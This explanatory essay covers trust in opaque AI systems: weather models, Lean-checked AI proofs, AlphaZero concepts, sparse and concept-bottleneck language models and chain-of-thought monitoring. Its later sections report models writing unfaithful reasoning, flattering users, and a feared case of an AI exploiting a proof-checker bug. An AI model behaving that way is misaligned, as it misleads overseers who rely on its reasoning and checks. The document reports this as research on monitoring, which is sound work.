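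In October, Hurricane Isaias struck near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models had first predicted a track towards south-eastern Louisiana, while Google DeepMind's model predicted one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The season's statistics are much better evidence than a single storm. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) points out that learned models vary in quality, so the DeepMind model's record does not extend to learned models in general.

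### What randomness cannot do

This does not mean that people should make decisions at random. Suppose the storm will hit a harbour if it turns right. Preparing the harbour costs €1 million, and being hit unprepared costs €10 million.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Trust the middle forecast and never prepare | €5 million |
| Draw one random forecast and do what it implies | €3 million |
| Prepare, because the ensemble gives a 50% risk | €1 million |

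The random forecast leads the harbour to prepare half the time, which costs €1 million, and to do nothing the other half, which costs €5 million on average. Its expected cost is the average of the two. The same holds for any single decision whose expected losses are known. If option i has expected loss Lᵢ and the decision-maker picks it with probability pᵢ, then

$$\sum_i p_i L_i \ge \min_i L_i$$

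because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. Randomising can at best tie with the best fixed choice. The ensemble helps the harbour because it reveals the losses, and the harbour should then act on them deterministically.

### Where else randomness helps

*Random forests* use randomness to make models differ. Besides choosing inputs at random, the training program gives each tree its own random resample of the cases. This makes each tree slightly worse, but the trees then make different mistakes, which partly cancel. If n trees each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

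$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

If 100 trees each have errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging their predictions reduces it only to 9.5 when the correlation between their errors is 0.9, but to 5.5 when the correlation is 0.3. Adding trees beyond 100 barely helps, because averaging doesn't remove the error they share.

Hurricane forecasters benefit from the same arithmetic when they average several models into a *consensus*. Alet and colleagues found that adding WeatherNext Cyclones, with a suitable weight, cut the track error of a consensus by 28% on average, partly because its errors differed from those of the physics models. Adding it also improved forecasts of wind speed several days ahead, even though it was less accurate than the existing consensus. Averaging can help without randomness if the models already differ. But the average is still a single forecast,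 so it can still predict that a storm will pass over the lighthouse.

Randomness helps a system explore when it learns from its own choices. Suppose a shop is testing two web pages and, by bad luck, the first few visitors to the better page buy nothing. A program that always shows the page with the best record so far will never show the better page again, so it won't discover the mistake. Showing a random page to one visitor in twenty fixes this. A fixed schedule could also explore, but random assignment ensures that the two groups of visitors don't differ systematically. The pneumonia records lacked random assignment because doctors had chosen who got intensive care. Random attempts also help when a program can check each one, as with mathematical proofs.

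In games with hidden information, being predictable is a weakness. A rock-paper-scissors player who follows any fixed pattern, such as always playing rock, loses to an opponent who works it out. A player who chooses each move with probability one third breaks even on average against any opponent. This doesn't contradict the inequality above, which assumes that the losses stay the same whatever the decision-maker's policy. Against an opponent known to play rock every time, the best reply is always paper. The random player can also publish the whole strategy without doing any worse, so randomness can protect a rule from manipulation without secrecy. For example, a tax office can announce that it will audit a random 2% of returns without helping anyone avoid an audit.

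### Accidental variation

Computer results can also vary by accident, because computers round numbers and the order of an addition can change the result. Adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in standard computer arithmetic gives totals that differ in the sixteenth decimal place, depending on which pair is added first. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. Forecast models, like the atmosphere, magnify small differences, so two runs of a supposedly deterministic model can differ visibly many days ahead.

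This variation has none of the benefits described above. Nobody chose its size to match the real uncertainty, and it makes errors hard to reproduce. Programmers can usually remove it by fixing the order of the calculations, though the program then runs more slowly. They can keep the useful randomness and still repeat a forecast exactly, because the random numbers come from a formula that starts from a *seed*. The same weather data, seed and order of calculation give the same ensemble. An auditor who needs to reproduce a decision can therefore ask for the seed instead of forbidding randomness.

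Chance also affects training, because a network starts from random weights. Alet, Price and colleagues found that one of their FGN networks produced unstable forecasts, although it differed from the others only in its training seed. They caught the problem in validation and trained a replacement.

### Have the models learned physics?

The evidence that learned models capture physics is mixed, and most of it concerns their behaviour. Lang and colleagues cite tests by Hakim and Masanam in which learned models behaved in a surprisingly physical way in classical forecast situations. The individual forecasts in GenCast's ensemble contain about the right amount of detail at each scale, even 15 days ahead. Training on cyclone records improved WeatherNext Cyclones' track forecasts by around six hours at long range, and its developers say it became better at the relevant physics. But a network could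 also produce these results by learning patterns that resemble the physics in familiar weather and fail elsewhere.

Some errors suggest that it does learn patterns of that sort. FGN's humidity maps sometimes show a faint honeycomb, which matches the mesh inside the network but no real feature of the atmosphere. Lang and Magnusson list traces of rain in deserts, odd pressures near mountains and false cold spells around the Red Sea. Physics models have errors too, but their developers can look for the equation responsible.

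Researchers also don't know why WeatherNext Cyclones can predict a storm's strength accurately with grid points 28 km apart. Google DeepMind calls this an open research question. Meteorologists had thought such predictions required a fine grid around the storm's core. If researchers could extract the answer from the network, they might learn something new about cyclones.

The learned models still depend on physics models. GenCast, FGN and AIFS ENS all start from an estimate of the current weather that a physics model helps to produce, and they were trained on a reconstruction of past weather made the same way. A weather service that switched off its physics model would lose the starting point for its neural network.

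### How forecasters use a model nobody can explain

Forecasters mostly treat the network as one more source of guidance with a known track record. They compare it with physics models, include it in a consensus, and correct for its systematic errors, such as making cyclones too weak. Human forecasters at the National Hurricane Center still issue the official forecast. ECMWF publishes lists of known faults, which serve some of the purposes of an explanation. For example, a forecaster who has read them will ignore a prediction of drizzle in the Sahara.

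Weather forecasting is the strongest case so far for London's argument that evidence of accuracy can replace an account of how a system works. Forecasts rarely change the weather, so they can be tested against what happens, whereas a doctor who acts on a prediction changes the outcome used to test it. The observations needed to check forecasts also arrive quickly and in huge numbers.

Even so, the record has the least data on the events that matter most, because few hurricanes hit any one coast. The record also covers a particular version of a model, and developers keep releasing new ones. Testing can also miss errors. AIFS Single ran in trials for more than a year before ECMWF made it operational, and six months later ECMWF had to release a new version to correct its rain forecasts.

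## Proofs and chess: opaque search whose results can be checked

In mathematics, people can check an answer before they rely on it, whereas a weather service learns how good a forecast was only after the weather has happened. With a good enough checker, people can use a system that nobody understands, even one that is usually wrong, because they can discard the wrong answers.

This works best when answers are much easier to check than to find. Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose a Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But checking 300 proposed names takes only 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, and the check works the same way whether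 the names came from a neural network or a lucky guess.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The table shows how fast this grows for a system that succeeds 2% of the time.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
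|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

The attempts have to differ, which is one more use for randomness, since a deterministic system would repeat the same failure a hundred times.

In practice attempts are correlated, because a system that fails on a problem once will probably fail on it again. Suppose the 2% is an average over many problems, and the system has a 4% chance per attempt on half of them and no chance on the rest. With a hundred attempts at each problem, it would then solve 49% of them instead of 87%, and no number of attempts would let it solve more than half.

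Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Large Language Monkeys* by giving a language model real software faults to repair and checking the repairs with automatic tests. The model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every fault had been equally hard and the attempts independent, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them.

Without a checker, the user of the 2% system has a hundred answers, of which about two are right, and can't tell which. Majority voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. On a yes-or-no question, the majority of 101 independent attempts is right about 98% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, and wrong about 98% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with far fewer than half the votes, as long as the mistakes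 are spread across many different answers.

Brown and colleagues also tried a small model on mathematics problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the model got 83% of the problems right at least once, and with 10,000 attempts, 98%. But voting and similar ways of choosing one answer often missed the right answers the model had found, and their accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the extra attempts.

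An unreliable checker also causes trouble, especially on harder problems. A checker might accept every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If 2% of attempts are right, it will accept about two right answers and one wrong one in every hundred attempts. If only one attempt in 10,000 is right, it will accept about a hundred wrong answers for each right one. A long search for a very rare answer therefore needs a checker that almost never accepts a wrong one.

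### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians have such a checker in the *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. It was created in 2013, and its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

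Suppose Mathlib contains a proof that the square of any even number is even, and someone wants to prove that 6² is even. The Lean proof applies the general theorem to the number 6 and to a proof that 6 is even. Lean then checks that the theorem accepts these inputs and that its conclusion, with 6 filled in, is exactly the statement being proved. For a statement such as 2 + 2 = 4, Lean can do the calculation. Proofs of millions of lines consist of steps like these.

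A small part of Lean called the *kernel* does this checking. It is deterministic and ignores where a proof came from, so people have to trust the kernel but not the proof's author.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combined this kind of checker with learned search. A neural network suggests the next step of a proof and estimates how much work remains. A search program follows the most promising suggestions, and Lean rejects invalid steps and reports what is left to prove after each valid one. The network then trains on the proofs that Lean accepted, so it improves without human solutions. The researchers produced about 80 million practice problems by automatically translating ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but this did little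 harm because the network could still practise on the mistranslated problems.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean, and the program took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. By late 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

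### What "checked in Lean" covers

A proof can pass Lean's checks and still not prove what people think it does. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. His Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any proof of it. A mistake is more dangerous when it makes the statement easier to prove than the intended one.

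Some statements also take a lot of reading to check. One Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of symmetries, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for about 290 of the theorems. For around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

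A written proof may also differ from the Lean proof that comes with it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises an argument by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen that this happened with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. When the two differ, a successful check supports the theorem but not the written proof.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that bug discoveries spiked briefly that year, when AI models became good at finding bugs. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and had it ready just in time for the largest test so far.

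### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, which determine how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. The hypothesis is that all of these points, apart from a well-understood family, have a real part of exactly ½.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the length of a written version at 60,000 pages.

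Volunteers checked it within a day. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certify four things:

1. The statement is the one already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
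4. Several independently written checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran further checks, which he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1.5 million definitions and theorems the proof relies on.

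The proof is therefore correct, with far more certainty than referees usually provide. A human-written proof can be readable and still be wrong. Torres reports that on the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Another mathematician had been reading it for months, but within about eight hours, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

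### How much of the proof people understand

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Mathematicians do know the proof's outline, though. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, the proof has one hard part and two that specialists understand well.

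The hard part puts an upper bound on certain sums over the primes up to x. The bound grows only slightly faster than the square root of x and holds throughout certain long ranges of x. The next part shows that a zero with real part above ½ would make the sums exceed this bound. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would make them swing by roughly x^0.6. Ignoring constants, that is 16 million when x is a trillion, compared with 1 million for the square root. So no zero can have real part above ½. Zeta's zeros are symmetric about ½, so none can have real part below it either.

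The argument for the ceiling is much harder to follow. It builds chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, and draws on several deep areas of number theory. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide, written with the help of AI, derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen simpler statements but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation that also leaves the crucial bound unproved. So twelve days after the announcement, people could explain how the ceiling implies the theorem, but they still relied on Lean for the ceiling itself.

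People understood the next big result faster. On 23 November, a few hours apart, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that two classes of problems called VP and VNP are different, as Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains the conjecture through the *permanent* of a table of numbers. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 30 × 30 table, each formula combines about 10³² products. A shortcut gives the determinant in about 9,000 multiplications, but nobody has found a comparable one for the permanent.

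The new proofs show that none exists. More precisely, computing the permanent of an n × n table using only additions and multiplications takes more than any fixed power of n steps. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof gives a minimum of

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

for some positive constant c. A fixed power such as n¹⁰ equals 2 to the power 10 log n, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is weaker but still enough. Neither settles the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which concerns computation in general.

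Both companies supplied Lean proofs along with written papers. Anthropic's paper has 70 pages and its Lean version about 73,000 lines (Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). No mathematician had gone through the paper when the company posted it, but Fortnow described its strategy the next day. The proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one by diagonalization, a technique as old as the field. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, thought the two companies' proofs used similar methods, but stressed that he understood little so far (Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

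People could check proofs without understanding them long before AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 on a manuscript by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When his supervisor asked for the intuition behind it, he "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, after co-writing a different proof.

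There are signs that mathematicians can work backwards from a checked proof to an understandable one. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) rewrote a proof about quantum computers that a researcher had found with AI. They organized it around four main steps and accepted weaker numerical bounds to make the ideas clearer. Lean (2026) describes how Johan Commelin's team, without fully understanding a proof by Peter Scholze, used the Lean program as a guide to verify and simplify it.

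Whether an unreadable proof is good enough depends on what people want from it. Someone who only needs the theorem as a step in another argument loses nothing. But Tao (2026) pointed out in September that a theoretical answer to the Navier–Stokes problem would hardly change weather prediction. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while solving it, and he feared that an AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results by how well "digested" they are and places the Riemann proof last.

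### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask in *After Math* whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. Chess players have had machines stronger than themselves for much longer than mathematicians have, so chess offers some evidence on whether experts can learn from an opaque system.

AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its strength is easy to verify. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, it won 155 and lost 6 (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*). But those results don't show why it chooses one quiet move over another.

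Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, published in *PNAS*. When AlphaZero's network processes a position, it produces a long list of internal numbers, z. The researchers took pairs of continuations from the same position, one that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it judged worse. They then looked for a list of weights, v, for which

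$$v \cdot z_{\text{preferred}} \ge v \cdot z_{\text{worse}}$$

at each move along the two continuations. They favoured lists in which most weights are zero. Each v is a candidate concept, such as a kind of plan, though it has no name.

Most candidate concepts were probably useless to people, so the researchers filtered them in two ways. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same kind. Second, they kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games, which suggests that people did not already know them.

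Four leading grandmasters took part in the human study. Each first tried to find the best moves in a set of puzzles that illustrated several concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better on the final set, by 6 to 42 percentage points, although nobody had explained the concepts to them in words.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The study had only four players and no control group, so practice or easier puzzles could account for some of the improvement. A gain of 6 points is only one more correct answer in sixteen. The scores measured whether players found AlphaZero's moves, and the study did not test whether they later won more games. The filters also selected concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another neural network, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge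 people could learn.

The method would also be hard to copy elsewhere. AlphaZero could supply as many positions as the researchers wanted, with a reliable evaluation of each, and the students were among the best players in the world. A hospital trying to learn what Mirai detects in mammograms could not generate new patients on demand, and would wait years to find out whether each lesson was right.

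### Decisions with no checker

Most decisions about people can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. A judge can't check in advance whether a defendant will reoffend, and if the defendant stays in prison, nobody will find out whether they would have reoffended if released. A bank sees whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether those it refused would have repaid. Running a risk model a hundred times and taking a vote would show how consistent it is, but the model could be consistently wrong, as the pneumonia models were about asthma.

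Some parts of such decisions can be checked. A bank can verify an applicant's records, confirm that its software applied the stated formula, and test whether a smaller loan would have been approved. Hospitals and banks can also measure how often a model is right across thousands of cases. But average accuracy gives much less assurance that the model is right about a particular patient than checking a proof gives that a theorem is true.

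A partial checker, such as a set of tests, can pass a program that fails on a case the programmers never considered. The harder a system searches for answers that pass, the more likely it is to find one that passes for the wrong reason.

A checked result also doesn't explain the system that produced it. Lean's check of Alpöge's proof is valid regardless of how Claude came up with the proof's ideas, but it doesn't show that anything else Claude produces is correct. If the same model recommends a treatment or assesses a borrower, its user needs some other reason to trust the answer.

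## Language models built to be easier to understand

People would have more reason to trust a language model's unchecked answers if they could follow how it reached them. Some developers have therefore tried to design models whose workings people can follow, and have begun to measure how much capability the models lose as a result.

### Why ordinary language models are hard to read

Nearly all language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Attention* layers add information from other tokens to each token's list. In the layers between them, thousands of units called *neurons* each respond to some pattern in a token's list and add something to it. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token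 that could come next.

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated ideas, which makes the model harder to understand. A leading explanation is *superposition*: the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. The table shows an invented model that stores three concepts in two neurons.

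| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 1 | 0 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a concept, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the numbers in that concept's row, adds the products, and treats a negative total as zero. A text about tennis scores 1 for tennis and 0 for the others. A text about both cooking and tennis scores only 0.5 for each. The scheme works well when the concepts rarely appear together, but anyone who inspects neuron 1 will see it react to all three.

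### Transformers with most weights set to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to discourage superposition by allowing each neuron very few connections. A weight of zero means that two parts of the model are not connected. Almost all the weights in an ordinary, or *dense*, transformer are nonzero, compared with about one in a thousand in the sparsest models the team built.

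The researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They gradually lowered the number of weights kept over the first half of training until it reached the target. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few places can't easily take part in many overlapping combinations.

Even a sparse model is too big to understand all at once, so the team isolated the part responsible for one behaviour at a time. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they gave every neuron and channel in the model an on-off switch, and trained the switches to leave as few parts on as possible while the model still did the task well. Parts switched off were held at their average value. The parts left on, with the connections between them,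 form a *circuit*. When the team instead disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

One task is to close a quotation. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The circuit for this has only nine connections and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
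2. Several layers later, when the model has to end the quotation, an attention unit uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. It copies the second neuron's value from there. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

A second circuit determines how many square brackets to close at the end of a list, which depends on whether the list sits inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text grows. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one among 20. When they tested the full model on long nested lists, it closed too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability, which the team had not analyzed, made the same mistake. Correctly predicting how models handle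 new inputs is better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram of the circuit.

The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, then traced each by hand in about a day of work. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also had other functions.

### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted Python code equally well, and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. But at a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse, which is a clear trade-off between interpretability and accuracy.

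Making the models wider reduced the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a wider model had smaller circuits and made better predictions, because each neuron had fewer connections and there were more ways to arrange them. The team could not sustain these gains beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

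The bigger drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because their nonzero weights are scattered, and hardware is faster at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion on other work. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the leading models.

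Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how much of a sparse model people could understand without choosing a task first. They set one nonzero weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered around words for speech such as "shouted". They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%.

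By this test, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. Those two models were trained on different kinds of text. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity helps, but even in the best case about 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule, and a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

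### Models that predict through named concepts

Another approach extends the concept bottleneck, which the knee X-ray model used, to language. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) report that their models classified text about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. They also built versions that generate text, which is harder because a model that writes about anything needs far more information than a list of concepts can hold, while such a list may cover everything a classifier needs to choose among a few labels. One early generative version, in *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), designed proteins, a narrower task than general writing.

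In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released a general-purpose model of this type with 8 billion weights, which it introduced in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026). Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain how it works. An ordinary transformer turns its last list of numbers directly into a score for each possible token. Steerling first splits that list into three parts, so that the score for token y is

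$$\text{score}(y) = n \cdot w_y + u \cdot w_y + r \cdot w_y$$

Here n is the part made of named concepts, u is the part made of unnamed ones, r is whatever is left over, and w_y is the model's list of numbers for token y. Each dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For the token "goalkeeper", the named concept "football" might contribute 3.1 points, other named concepts 0.4, unnamed concepts 1.2 and the leftover part 0.5, for a total of 5.2. These figures are invented, but real ones would be the actual amounts the model adds up, not estimates of them, just as the points for age and asthma were in the pneumonia model.

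Steerling has 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. It uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token. To get the names, the team had a language model tag millions of passages, then grouped similar tags and had a language model name each group. Nine people checked a sample of 100 concepts by reading the words most closely associated with each. They recognised a concept in 55% of their answers and found the words incoherent in 17%.

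Unlike most language models, Steerling starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in any order. Because its training constantly included blanks, people can measure how much a word in the prompt mattered by comparing it with a blank. This avoids SHAP's problem of testing a model on loan applicants who could not exist.

### How Steerling performs

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with models of similar size, which by their count used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training. The table shows average percentage scores on seven tests for the basic models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

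| Model | Basic version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The basic version scores about 10% below the average of the five other models, a result the researchers call competitive. The chat version scores about 26% below the average. LLaDA, the most similar of the five in design because it also fills in blanks, leads by 10 points in one comparison and 21 in the other. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

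It's hard to say how much of this deficit comes from the concepts. Steerling trained on less text than several rivals, with little mathematics or code. The team also blanked out too much of the text late in training, which cut the model's score on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter until further training reversed the drop.

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. That conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because every model used the same list of concepts, so the layer made up about 89% of the weights at the smallest sizes but only 4% in Steerling. The smallest models were bound to do badly, which makes the larger ones appear to catch up quickly. The researchers acknowledge this bias.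 At full size, they compare Steerling only with other developers' models, so the layer's effect on performance at that size remains unknown.

One of their own trials gives more direct evidence of a trade-off. They tried removing the leftover part so that every prediction would have to go through the concepts, but the model became so much less capable that they kept that part.

### What the named concepts leave out

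In the instruction-following version, about 89% of the size of each prediction comes from concepts and the rest from the leftover part. That 89% includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction people can put into words. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes searching the unnamed concepts afterwards and finding some for British spelling, typing errors and broken characters. Labelling concepts this way is the kind of post-hoc explanation the design was supposed to make unnecessary.

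The names can also be incomplete. A concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, the same leakage that affects image models. Training discouraged overlap between the named and unnamed parts, but the measured overlap nearly doubled, from 1.5 to 2.9, when the team trained Steerling to follow instructions.

Most importantly, the concepts explain only the last step. The transformer below them, which determines that a passage is about football, is as opaque as any other. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. In this respect, Steerling is much like the tabular method TICL3, whose final formula is readable but depends on an opaque measure of similarity.

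People can turn the named concepts up or down without retraining the model, a control that ordinary models lack. In tests on 72 concepts, a language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Turning up a concept made it appear more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.25 versus 0.91), but the writing was noticeably worse (1.06 versus 1.59). The prompting scores come from an earlier version of the model.

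### Reasoning written in words

Many language models now write out long reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This makes part of their work readable without any change to the transformer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, such as multiplying two large numbers, it can write down intermediate results and read them back, which makes the text part of the calculation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who come from several rival AI companies, call the ability to monitor this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

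The text may not be *faithful*, meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Much of the processing happens inside the model's layers and never appears in words. Training usually rewards a good answer, and the text can help produce one without fully describing how the model reached it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models left out things that had influenced them or justified a decision after making it.

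Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, argue that people usually need something less demanding than faithfulness. They call a model *monitorable* if a reader can tell from its output whether it did some particular thing, such as rely on a hint. This also depends on the reader, because reasoning in French is useless to someone who knows no French. They score it as

$$\text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of other cases cleared}$$

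A reader who catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, while guessing scores 0.25. Plain accuracy would mislead here, as it did with the hepatitis patients, because the behaviour is often rare.

The hard part is knowing what really influenced the model. In some tests, Guan and colleagues ran the same question with and without a hint. If the answer changed, the hint must have caused the change, and the reader should find signs of the hint in the reasoning. In others, they used mathematics problems that can be solved only with certain theorems, and checked whether the reader could tell which theorem the model had used.

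Across 13 such evaluations, monitoring models by reading their reasoning worked much better than looking only at their actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitoring worked less well on some tests, including one of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses these tests to estimate what developers give up to get legible reasoning. The company trained models across a hundredfold range of computing budgets and let each reason for different lengths of time. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more processing per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

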